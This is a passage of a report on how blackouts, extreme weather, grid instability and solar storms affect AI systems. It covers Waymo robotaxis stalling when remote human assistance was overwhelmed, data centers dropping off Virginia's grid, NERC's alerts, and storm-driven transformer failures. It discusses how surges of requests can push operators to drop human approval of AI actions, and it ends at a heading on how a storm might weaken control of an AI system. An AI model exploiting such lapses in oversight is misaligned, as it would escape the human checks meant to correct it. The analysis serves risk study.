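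Like remote assistance, Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency workers fell behind. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, 911 calls were about 40% above the daily average, and the fire department's calls were up 58%. When a car waited too long for a remote worker, dispatchers had to call the hotline, and sometimes firefighters then had to move the car.

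Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March that responders had become "a default roadside assistance", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, so ordinary understaffing may have been part of the problem.

Any AI system that refers difficult cases to people could have this weakness. For example, a company might let AI agents manage its computer network but require a person to approve risky changes. If a cyberattack triggers thousands of requests in an hour, the company can make the agents wait, and lose their help when it needs them most, or let them proceed without approval. Waymo's cars waited and blocked streets. An operator more worried about delays might drop the human check, leaving the system to make risky decisions without oversight.

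The COVID-19 pandemic put a similar strain on human reviewers in 2020. Many American hospitals used a model that alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were probably sicker. But doctors and nurses had to check them all at a busy time, and the University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020.

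The pandemic also caused distribution shift, which made some models less accurate. The grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to predict which products stores had in stock. When shoppers began emptying the shelves in March 2020, a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). Instacart had time to adjust its models because the new conditions lasted for months. A blackout may be over in a day, so a company has to prepare its systems and staff beforehand.

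### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo product director told the March hearing that in such an outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training, but it wouldn't tell the city when it would increase its capacity to respond.

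The main fix therefore makes the cars need human checks less often instead of adding capacity to handle them. That is sensible if the checks add little safety, as the 7,000 crossings suggest may be the case at dark signals. Remote workers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. But the fix removes a precaution during an emergency, when the streets may be at their most unpredictable, and it doesn't help with shocks that leave the traffic lights on.

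On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to see the city's fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Mayor Lurie then wrote to the state asking for stricter rules, citing reports that the manual overrides for public safety workers had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

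In August the state nevertheless let Waymo expand into more of California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the commission's staff had first asked the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Citing the blackout, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The commission's staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

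On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several robotaxis blocked traffic on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing early keeps robotaxis from getting stranded in the way of ambulances, but it also leaves people with fewer ways to travel in bad weather. Smith had objected in July that an emergency room technician still needs to get to the hospital. A city with taxis, buses and private cars can manage without robotaxis for a few days, but it would be much harder if robotaxis had replaced most of those alternatives.

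## Climate shocks, data centers and the power grid

When Winter Storm Fern hit the United States in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright let grid operators tell data centers to run on their backup generators, hoping to prevent power failures. Cold weather raises demand for heating just when ice can bring down power lines and freeze equipment at power stations. When data centers generate their own power, the grid can send more to homes. Power failures can also disrupt AI systems, as one did in San Francisco a month before the storm.

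A data center's customers shouldn't notice a switch to generators as long as the generators work. But the site loses some of its margin of safety, because the generators are normally the backup for the grid. If one breaks down while they are already running, the site has to draw power from a grid that has little to spare. A storm can also ice over the roads that fuel trucks use, so one event could cause shortages of both grid power and diesel. Wright's permission alone doesn't show that any data center switched to generators or that any AI service slowed down.

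The idea of using backup power persisted after the storm. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A*, an emergency order issued in 2026, cites a recommendation from the government's July 2025 AI action plan to use existing backup power when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, received an emergency authorization in May 2026, and a hot summer followed.

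PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Preliminary figures from Dominion Energy, the local utility, accompany Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. They show that the ten highest demand peaks in Dominion's zone all occurred between January 2025 and July 2026. Four came on the first four days of July 2026, and the other six came in cold weather. The record, 25,192 megawatts (MW) on July 3 at 100°F, was only slightly higher than a peak on February 9, when it was 13°F. Data centers make up roughly 27% of peak demand there. Because they run all year, heating and air conditioning now add to a much larger base of demand.

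PJM (2026) lists four hot weather alerts for August, up to the 28th, but no ordered blackouts. However, the grid's spare capacity is shrinking. POWER Magazine reports that PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for about 30,000 MW of it. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations years ahead to be available. The auction for 2028–2029 fell about 6,800 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, and the previous one also fell short. If data centers keep coming online faster than power stations, a heat wave that the grid would have survived in 2024 may require blackouts in 2029, even if no AI system malfunctions.

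### How a voltage dip takes data centers off the grid

Data centers can also disturb the grid more suddenly. On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand in northern Virginia, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, disappeared after a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) reconstructs the event. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grids. It found that all the lost demand came from data centers and that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it. The data centers had left by themselves, roughly as follows:

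1. A lightning arrester on the line failed and caused a short circuit. Current rushed into the fault, and nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.
2. Circuit breakers isolated the line within 42 milliseconds, as they should, and the voltage recovered.
3. In the data centers, uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) detected the dip and switched the computers to batteries. Most battery systems switch back as soon as the voltage returns to normal.
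4. The breakers automatically closed again to test the line, because many faults are temporary. A branch may touch a line and then fall clear, for example. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip. There were six dips in 82 seconds.
5. Some data centers count dips. Typically, if there are three within a minute, the site moves to its backup system and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand.

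About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. Some data centers also have a rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts. These can disconnect on the first dip, and somebody usually has to reconnect them manually too.

Each rule makes sense on its own, since a utility wants to restore a line quickly and three dips in a minute give a data center's operator good reason to doubt the supply. Together, the two rules kept data center load off the grid for several hours after a fault that lasted a few hundredths of a second. If the utility had waited more than a minute before each of the later rounds of attempts to restore the line, a counter with the typical setting would never have reached three. NERC recommends that utilities consider data centers when they choose these intervals, but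 longer intervals would delay the return of some lines and wouldn't help with sites that disconnect on the first dip.

Longer intervals also wouldn't help if the dips came from different lines. In a thunderstorm or an ice storm, several lines may fault within a minute, and data centers across a region could reach their limits together even if every fault were temporary. None of the documented cases involved such a storm, but this is probably the most direct way severe weather could cause this kind of failure.

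### Why losing demand is dangerous

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large amount of demand disappears, power stations briefly keep supplying the old amount. The surplus speeds up their turbines, which raises the grid's frequency above the American standard of 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment, and protective devices may disconnect generators to prevent this, which can leave the grid short of power.

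Utilities have planned for decades for the sudden loss of a big power station, but they have had less reason to plan for the sudden loss of equally large demand. In 2024 the effects were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 7% above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it. Reconnection can also cause trouble. If 1,500 MW of data centers reconnected at once, power stations would have to supply that much more power immediately, so NERC wants utilities to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

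The danger also depends on the weather. It may be greatest on a mild night, when few people are worried about the grid, because many power stations are already running at their minimum and can't reduce output much further if data centers disconnect unexpectedly. On a very hot afternoon, when a grid is short of power, losing some demand may even help, at least until it returns.

### A larger loss in July 2026

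At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Dominion's preliminary finding is that improperly tightened bolts let a connection overheat, so summer weather apparently did not cause the failure. About 3,800 MW of data center demand moved to backup power, and PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute. PJM called it the largest such event in its history. Events in July 2024 and February 2025 had each involved losses of about 1,500 MW.

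The data centers disconnected in two waves, of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW. Together these exceed 3,800 MW, perhaps because some demand came back in between. According to PJM, the first wave raised the voltage, which caused the second. If so, this was a small example of the feedback in the cascade models, in which each round of failures causes the next, though here it stopped after two rounds.

Dominion's timeline suggests that counters like those of 2024 could instead have produced much the same pattern. Breakers had tried and failed to reconnect the line 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, and similar attempts came a few seconds before the first. The difference matters because losses caused by counters would stop once every site that uses one had left the grid, whereas a voltage feedback could in principle spread to sites that never detected the original fault.

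Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, about twice as far from normal as in 2024. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes, well within the 30 that standards allow, and the data centers returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. According to Utility Dive, PJM still began considering stricter requirements for data centers.

Little seems to have gone wrong inside the data centers either. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, says a facility in such an event "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", so the backup worked from the operator's point of view. This is almost the reverse of the San Francisco blackout, where the AI systems failed. Buffers that protect AI services from the grid can make the grid less stable, and an AI company that looked only at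 its own service records would see no problem.

AI is only partly responsible for all this. Northern Virginia's data centers also store files, stream videos and process payments, and neither NERC's review nor PJM's account separates AI from these other uses. AI contributes mostly by making the clusters grow. Savalia cites NERC's count of two losses above 1,000 MW at data centers in 2025, with many more above 100 MW, and says that similar events in Texas have become more common since 2023. The grid absorbed 3,800 MW without harm, but it may not be able to absorb twice as much.

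### Too sensitive or badly coordinated?

Engineers disagree about whose problem this is. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said in August that the data centers "are too sensitive" and disconnect too early. On this view, they should ride through such a fault by staying connected during the brief dip. PJM had the same trouble with solar and wind farms, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

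Savalia thinks the problem in the 2024 event was a lack of coordination among protective devices, not their sensitivity. Engineers normally design these devices to act in sequence, so that the one closest to a fault opens first and the others wait. Data centers have thousands of nearly identical devices with no such order, because companies copied the same designs from site to site. No individual setting was wrong. When data centers were a small part of demand, switching to batteries too often did almost no harm, while switching too late could crash the computers.

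If data centers are too sensitive, they should change their settings, but if the problem is coordination, utilities also have to publish how their lines reconnect so that data centers can plan for it. Savalia's employer has an interest in sharing the burden with utilities, but the 2024 record supports his point about the counters, which would have caused far less trouble with a different reconnection schedule. The 2026 event fits PJM's view better, at least if high voltage alone caused the second wave.

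Savalia also points out that the equipment that caused these events is the same equipment governments want to use in emergencies. When data centers switch to generators at a grid operator's request, as in Winter Storm Fern, they relieve a shortage, but switching without warning may cause an emergency. A company that wants credit for switching on request will have to show that it can prevent unannounced switching.

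### Power swings from AI training

Sudden swings in power demand are a grid problem that comes mainly from AI. To train a large model, a company divides the work among thousands of chips, which all compute and then pause to exchange results at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, reports that a data center's power use could rise or fall suddenly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips waited at once, or when a training run started or stopped.

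As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 chips each use 1,000 watts while computing and 500 watts while waiting. Total demand then rises and falls by 50 MW in every cycle. If a cycle takes two seconds, demand fluctuates at 0.5 hertz. Large grids have natural oscillations, often between 0.1 and 1 hertz, in which generators in distant regions speed up and slow down against each other. Fluctuations in demand that match the frequency of one of these oscillations can make it grow, just as well-timed pushes send a child's swing higher. Faster fluctuations may also strain the shafts of nearby turbines.

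Companies can reduce the swings. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) considers giving the chips meaningless work during the pauses, limiting how fast their power use can change, and installing batteries to absorb the difference. The first option wastes electricity and the last costs money, while most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid, so companies have little reason to do more than they must.

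NERC issued its alert of May 4, 2026 because it had observed sudden losses of demand and significant oscillations, which develop within seconds and leave operators almost no time to react, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

### NERC's alert

NERC had already sent grid companies a lower-level alert in September 2025 with recommendations on large new customers. ESIG's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), a set of slides for a June 2026 industry workshop, summarizes the companies' answers. Many had no process for working with transmission owners and local distribution companies to set protection requirements for large customers, and many said they were waiting for somebody else, usually the regional grid operator. MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* adds that some design and performance criteria for large facilities were missing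 from their connection agreements.

NERC then moved quickly. A timetable from NERC (2026) gave trade groups and regulators one week in April to comment on a draft. The final alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), was a Level 3, the highest level. Its main finding was that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with "computational loads", a term that covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers. It set out seven "essential actions":

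| Action | Who should act | What NERC wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Planners and owners of transmission lines | Require details from each site, including its UPS settings, how fast its demand can change and whether it trains AI |
| 2. Studies | Planners | Find out how much computing an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make data centers leave |
| 3. Changes | Planning coordinators | Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches purpose, as when a cryptocurrency mine becomes an AI training center |
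| 4. Testing | Owners of transmission lines | Test new sites before normal operation, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running |
| 5. Staying connected | Planners and owners of transmission lines | Make sure that ordinary, quickly cleared faults no longer cause large losses of demand |
| 6. Recording | Owners of transmission lines | Install devices that record how data centers behave during disturbances |
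| 7. Communication | Grid operators | Set up direct contact with data centers and give them instructions to prevent emergencies |

According to its own text, the alert "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take the seven actions, and companies will face no penalties for failing to take them. They did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer NERC's questions by August 3. Press coverage often made the alert sound compulsory. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* ran a headline saying that it "mandates action", and Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks* (2026) described NERC as directing grid operators to act immediately. NERC added to the confusion in its July update, which describes the actions as ones that companies "must implement", whereas the June workshop slides used the word "urged".

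The alert also went only to grid companies. Data centers weren't registered with NERC and didn't have to follow its standards, although their settings had caused the losses in 2024. A transmission company can ask a data center to change its counter, but the alert doesn't require either of them to act.

Companies had to answer NERC by August 3, 12 days after the July 22 event. No public summary of their answers seems to have appeared by early December. NERC has to send federal regulators an anonymized summary, and the one for the previous alert came out about six months after that alert. NERC asked companies whether they already take each action, how much work it would be and whether they plan to start in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. The answers should therefore show what companies intend to do, but not whether data centers will stay connected during the next fault.

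On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for computational loads by the end of the year. NERC's spring draft would have registered sites that use at least 20 MW. By October, the reported threshold was 50 MW, for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). That leaves out many smaller sites, which may be a mistake if they share the same designs, because 100 sites of 40 MW that disconnect at the same time are as disruptive as one site of 4,000 MW.

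In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal would require data centers to stay connected during disturbances on transmission lines (PJM, 2026). PJM had said in August that NERC's first standards would not set a minimum ride-through requirement for voltage dips, but that one would probably follow in 2027. Texas's own ride-through requirements had already taken effect on August 1. Timing matters because data centers are hard to change once they are running. Savalia concedes that some existing sites can't ride through a serious dip.

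### Could climate change weaken AI governance?

Storms and heat waves act within days, but climate change might also affect AI risk over decades by damaging the governments that are supposed to regulate AI. Harvests fail more often, food prices rise and people leave places they can no longer farm. Governments spend more on disaster relief and have less money and attention for anything else. Voters lose patience with international cooperation. A government in this position might cut the staff who test AI models, or refuse to accept limits on an industry that promises growth.

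The general form of this argument comes from *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argues that researchers have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change, and that warming could be a risk factor for global catastrophe. Warming might set off other disasters such as wars, or strain societies in so many ways that several systems fail together. It might also leave humanity less able to recover from a separate catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. In one scenario with high emissions and a growing population, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. The affected areas include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

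A study of AI could start from that last detail, by checking which AI developers and regulators are in the places that climate change will hit hardest. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, which are large and comparatively rich, so the effects on them would probably be indirect. *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) describes a possible "broken world" in which many national governments collapse but some survive. AI development might continue in the countries whose governments survive, with fewer outsiders able to object. The paper doesn't make this argument about AI, and nobody seems to have worked it out in detail.

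Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied to Kemp and colleagues in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They argued that research already leans too heavily on extreme scenarios, including emissions paths that no longer look plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that using a high-emissions scenario is different from studying how societies might break down, and that such studies remain rare. Both points can be true. But if the extreme paths are unlikely, so are the largest effects on governments, which weakens the first link between climate change and AI risk.

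The evidence gets weaker with each step. It is strong for the effects of heat on crops. For conflict, Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, asked 11 experts with different views. They agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but considered other causes, such as poverty and weak states, much more important. The last step, from a strained government to worse control of AI, is plausible but has almost no direct evidence. A good test would compare changes in AI policy after major droughts or floods with changes in similar countries that had none. It would also have to account for weak governments, which may handle both disasters and AI badly even if neither affects the other.

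There are also reasons to doubt the direction of the effect. Supervising AI costs far less than building it, so a government short of money could still afford supervision, while a poorer world might build AI more slowly. The grid provides a small counterexample. In 2026, record demand and repeated losses of load came with more regulation of data centers, in Texas and at the federal level. Those rules concern voltage and are unlikely to make AI models safer, but they show that visible strain can push regulators to act, particularly when the industry is part of the cause.

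How much climate change affects AI risk probably depends mostly on timing. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, the slow effects of climate change on governments will hardly have begun. Those effects matter more under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which AI weakens society over decades, because both kinds of damage would build up in the same institutions.

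## An extreme geomagnetic storm

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that begins with an eruption on the Sun. It can affect power lines across a continent within minutes, whereas heat waves and ice storms strain the grid one region at a time and are usually forecast days ahead. The usual benchmark is the Carrington Event of 1859, when telegraph operators in North America and Europe lost control of their machines and some received electric shocks, according to PreventionWeb's *Model maps solar storms across 1 million miles around Earth*. No storm of that size has struck a modern power grid, so we have to calculate the effect on AI, which would depend mostly on how long the power stayed off.

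### From the Sun to a transformer

In a coronal mass ejection, the Sun expels a cloud of electrically charged gas that carries a magnetic field. A fast cloud reaches the Earth in less than a day. If its field points south when it arrives, it connects with the Earth's field and feeds energy into the space around the planet. Strong currents then flow in the upper atmosphere, and the magnetic field at ground level changes from minute to minute. A cloud whose field points north has much less effect, which is one reason forecasters can watch an eruption and still not know how bad the storm will be.

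A changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground. This field is weaker, and the hazard lower, where the rock conducts electricity well. O'Callaghan, a science journalist, gives the northwestern Appalachians as an example. Love, Bedrosian and Kelbert (2026) found in *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* that past damage to American telegraph, telephone and power systems was concentrated in the East and Midwest.

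Long power lines connect to the ground at both ends through transformers, so the electric field can drive a current through them. For example, a field of 10 volts per kilometer along a 100-kilometer line adds up to 1,000 volts. That is very little for a line that runs at 500,000 volts, but if the whole circuit has a resistance of only 5 ohms, it drives a current of 200 amperes. This current may take from ten seconds to 15 minutes to complete a cycle, while the grid's own current completes 60 cycles a second. The storm's current therefore acts almost like direct current in a transformer.

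Transformers are built for alternating current, which magnetizes an iron core in one direction and then the other. The near-direct current adds a constant push in one direction, so once per cycle the core reaches the limit of how strongly it can be magnetized, and the transformer draws a burst of extra current.

If many transformers do this together, they use up the reactive power that maintains the grid's voltage. The bursts also distort the current, which may cause protective relays to disconnect equipment that supports the voltage. The grid can then collapse within minutes, usually with little permanent damage, and operators can restart it in hours or days. Heat also ages a transformer's insulation over hours and may eventually destroy the transformer.

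### Quebec in 1989 and the storm of May 2024

On March 13, 1989, a storm brought down Quebec's grid in less than two minutes. Protective devices disconnected equipment to save it, the voltage collapsed, and about six million people lost power. The blackout lasted nine hours, according to PreventionWeb's *Scientists map the hidden electrical structure of the U.S*. Equipment damage was only about $6.5 million. A storm in late 2003 also blacked out the area around Malmö in Sweden (Europhysics News, 2025).

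The storm of May 10–11, 2024, was the largest in over 20 years, and no grid failed. *The May 2024 geomagnetic storm* (Horne, Angling and colleagues, 2026) reviews its effects in Britain. The highest current measured on the British grid was 14 amperes, in Scotland. England and Wales have no instruments to measure these currents, so researchers used a model, which gave a maximum of 68 amperes at a substation in Cornwall. Currents above about 50 amperes per phase can damage transformers or destabilize a grid.

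New Zealand, which is at a similar magnetic latitude, was better prepared. Its grid operator, Transpower, measures these currents at more than 80 transformers and had planned which lines to switch off to protect the transformers most at risk, which could cut the currents by up to half in some areas. Even so, one transformer in Dunedin carried 113 amperes. A once-in-a-century storm might drive as much as 605 amperes through the country's grid if operators did nothing, so the good result in 2024 is limited evidence of how the grid would cope with an extreme storm.

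Estimates of how unusual the 2024 storm was also differ. Horne and colleagues cite an analysis that classes it as a once-in-12.5-years event, while the American study described next places it between the 50-year and 100-year levels. The two figures probably measure different things, since a storm can be fairly ordinary globally and still produce a rare electric field under Minnesota.

### A 250-year storm in the United States

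The most detailed American estimate comes from Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, published in final form in AGU Advances in September 2026. They used magnetic records of storms from 1985 to 2024 and a survey of how well the ground conducts electricity. For each site, they fitted a curve to the peak electric fields of past storms and extended it to storms expected once every 100, 150, 200 and 250 years. At the worst site, the field reaches about 32 volts per kilometer in a 250-year storm, compared with about 12 in May 2024.

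They then applied these fields to a map of 10,464 substations and 16,256 high-voltage lines and calculated the current in the transformers. Details of the real equipment are mostly secret, so they repeated the calculation many times with different plausible designs, ages and ground connections. They converted each current into a probability that heat would make a transformer malfunction or that its protection would wrongly disconnect it. They assigned people and businesses to nearby substations, counted those whose substation failed, and used an economic model to add losses along supply chains.

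A 100-year storm would cut power to 3.5 million people and cost $1.22 billion a day, according to the published results reported in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. A 250-year storm would affect up to 5 million people, about 1.5% of the population, and cost $1.81 billion a day. The figures in a draft of the paper were 10% to 20% higher.

Oughton and colleagues describe their results as generally a lower bound, because the model covers only transformer heating. It leaves out voltage collapse, which is how Quebec's grid failed, and failures that spread from one substation to the next. But other simplifications push the estimate up. In the model, every site reaches its peak field at the same moment, which wouldn't happen in a real storm, and operators don't rearrange the grid to protect it. The true figure is probably higher than 5 million, but it could be lower.

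The model also had mixed success against measurements from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large utility, in May 2024. The correlation between predicted and measured currents ranged from 0.70 at the best site to 0.02, or almost none, at the worst. At some sites, always predicting the average current would have been more accurate. The model reproduced slow changes, which matter most for heating, better than fast ones.

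### Why other estimates are so much higher

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for a better-protected grid, cites US losses of $600 billion to $2.6 trillion from blackouts that could last months or years. According to the consulting firm Korn Ferry, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies puts the cost at $2.4 trillion over several years, or $9.1 trillion worldwide in a more extreme case. In a 2017 study, Oughton and colleagues estimated that the United States would lose $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day.

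Most of the gap comes from how many people lose power and for how long. The 2017 study assumed blackouts covering 8% to 66% of the population rather than calculating which transformers would fail. Its losses work out at roughly $190 to $240 a day for each person without power, while the new study implies a higher figure of about $360. A loss of $2.6 trillion would take almost four years to build up at $1.81 billion a day, but nine weeks at $41.5 billion a day.

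The trillion-dollar estimates therefore depend on a blackout that is both very large and very long. A voltage collapse could black out a large area, and the loss of hundreds of transformers could make the blackout last. But a collapse also partly protects transformers, because those it switches off stop overheating. A grid that fails in the first two minutes may keep most of its transformers intact. The worst case is probably a grid that stays up for hours while its transformers overheat, and then fails.

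Experts disagree about how ready the power industry is. O'Callaghan quotes David Boteler of Natural Resources Canada as saying that companies already design grids to handle a 100-year storm. Jeffrey Love of the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), who co-wrote the new study, has said that an intense storm could be far more hazardous than the industry is prepared for. Oughton told CNN that outages might last hours, days or weeks, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). The evidence from 1989 and 2024 fits that range better than it fits outages lasting years.

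### The odds in a decade and in a century

A 250-year storm has a 1-in-250 chance of being equaled or exceeded in any year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such storm in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/250)ⁿ. The same formula works for other return periods.

| Return period | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 years | 57% | Over 99% |
| 100 years | 10% | 63% |
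| 250 years | 4% | 33% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 10% |

The 10-year column may matter more for AI. If the most dangerous period in AI development is the next decade, a 250-year storm has about a 4% chance of falling within it. Years aren't quite independent, because solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years. The Sun is now past its recent peak, but some of the largest storms have come during this declining phase. A bigger problem is that nobody can measure a 250-year storm reliably from 39 years of records. *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?* (Mathewson, 2026) reports on a study suggesting that the most extreme storms could do more damage than scientists had thought.

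A solar storm could also arrive during a heat wave or a hurricane, a case Oughton and colleagues leave for future research. Weather on Earth doesn't affect the Sun, so the overlap would be a coincidence. If a grid is under serious strain for 30 days a year, about 8% of solar storms would hit it during that strain. The chance of a 250-year storm hitting the strained grid within a century is then about 3%. The damage could be far worse than from the storm alone, because transformers would already be hot and the grid would have little power to spare.

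### Data centers, diesel and spare transformers

In the study, the riskiest areas are the Upper Midwest, the Great Lakes and a band that runs up the Appalachians into the Northeast. USGS has also mapped the hazard from Boston to Washington, close to the data centers of northern Virginia. Those data centers share a grid with the rest of the East, and a voltage problem in Maine could spread as far as Washington if operators don't isolate it early. Texas has a mostly separate grid and lies farther south. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the state as a prime destination for data centers. Nobody seems to have published a map that compares the locations of AI data centers with storm exposure, but the storm in the study would probably leave most American AI capacity with power.

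AI companies could then move some work from Virginia to Texas, provided the Texas sites had idle chips. *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom*, a commentary, argues that data centers make the storm more dangerous by straining the grid. This is plausible, since a grid with less spare capacity can absorb fewer failures, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Falling voltage could also make many data centers disconnect at once, as they did in Virginia in 2024.

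Where the grid fails, data centers run on batteries for the first few minutes and then on diesel generators. They commonly store enough fuel for one to three days. A well-run site would therefore lose little function in a repeat of Quebec's nine-hour blackout, but it would need fuel deliveries to keep running through a two-week blackout.

Those deliveries would have to total about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks, for a 100 MW data center, since a generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour. Data centers account for some 6,800 MW of peak demand in Dominion's part of Virginia, and running them all on diesel would take about 1,400 trucks a day. Hospitals, water plants and telephone companies would need fuel at the same time. After a few days, most of the data centers would probably have to shut down or run only their most important services.

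The time needed to restore the grid itself would depend on how many transformers burned out. Oughton and colleagues give a range of days to more than a year for replacing one. A utility with a spare nearby, or another route for the power, may restore service quickly. Otherwise it has to order a new transformer, which manufacturers often design for a specific site. According to *Solar Storms*, an online essay that readers corrected on several points, a large transformer weighs 200 to 400 tons, and North America has only about 30 of the special rail cars that can carry one. If a storm destroyed 100 transformers in a week, even utilities with spares might have to wait for a rail car.

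### Could radiation corrupt AI chips?

Solar eruptions can also send out a burst of very fast particles, a separate hazard from the magnetic disturbance. A particle that strikes a chip may flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1. In a training run, which adjusts billions of numbers over weeks, such an error could in principle damage the model without anyone noticing.

The particles mainly endanger satellites, because the atmosphere absorbs most of them. Radiation at ground level rose only slightly for a few hours in May 2024. Some satellite operators even recorded fewer chip errors than usual, probably because the clouds from the Sun deflected cosmic rays from outside the solar system. *C-SWIM* (2026), which models a once-in-a-century particle storm, also focuses on satellites.

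A much larger burst in February 1956 raised radiation at some ground stations to roughly 50 times its normal level. An hour at that level would have given chips on the ground about as much radiation as two ordinary days. Nobody seems to have published measurements of chip errors in data centers during a solar storm, but that much extra radiation would probably be hard to notice because AI companies already cope with frequent faults. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. Data-center memory corrects most single flipped bits, and companies regularly save copies of a model during training so they can return to an earlier one.

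### Automatic satellites in May 2024

The clearest case of a solar storm disrupting automated systems happened in orbit. The storm heated the upper atmosphere, which expanded and slowed satellites in low orbits. About 300 satellites had been maneuvering before the storm, but almost 5,000 maneuvered on May 11. Most belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, and adjusted their orbits automatically using satellite navigation, without information on where other satellites were. Meanwhile, the storm was causing satellite navigation errors of up to 60 meters on the ground.

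There were no known collisions. But British authorities issued 2,560 collision warnings to satellite operators that month, 35% more than in April, and needed about two days before they could trust orbit predictions again. As with Waymo's cars in San Francisco, one event made thousands of machines act at the same time, and the people responsible for watching them fell behind. Unlike the cars, the satellites acted without waiting for permission, but this was not a loss of control because they did what their operators had designed them to do.

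### How a storm might lead to a loss of control

A storm could make a loss of control more likely only by weakening the people or procedures that keep an AI system in check, because it doesn't give the system new abilities or goals. The research on solar storms doesn't seem to address this possibility, so the following two routes are conjecture.

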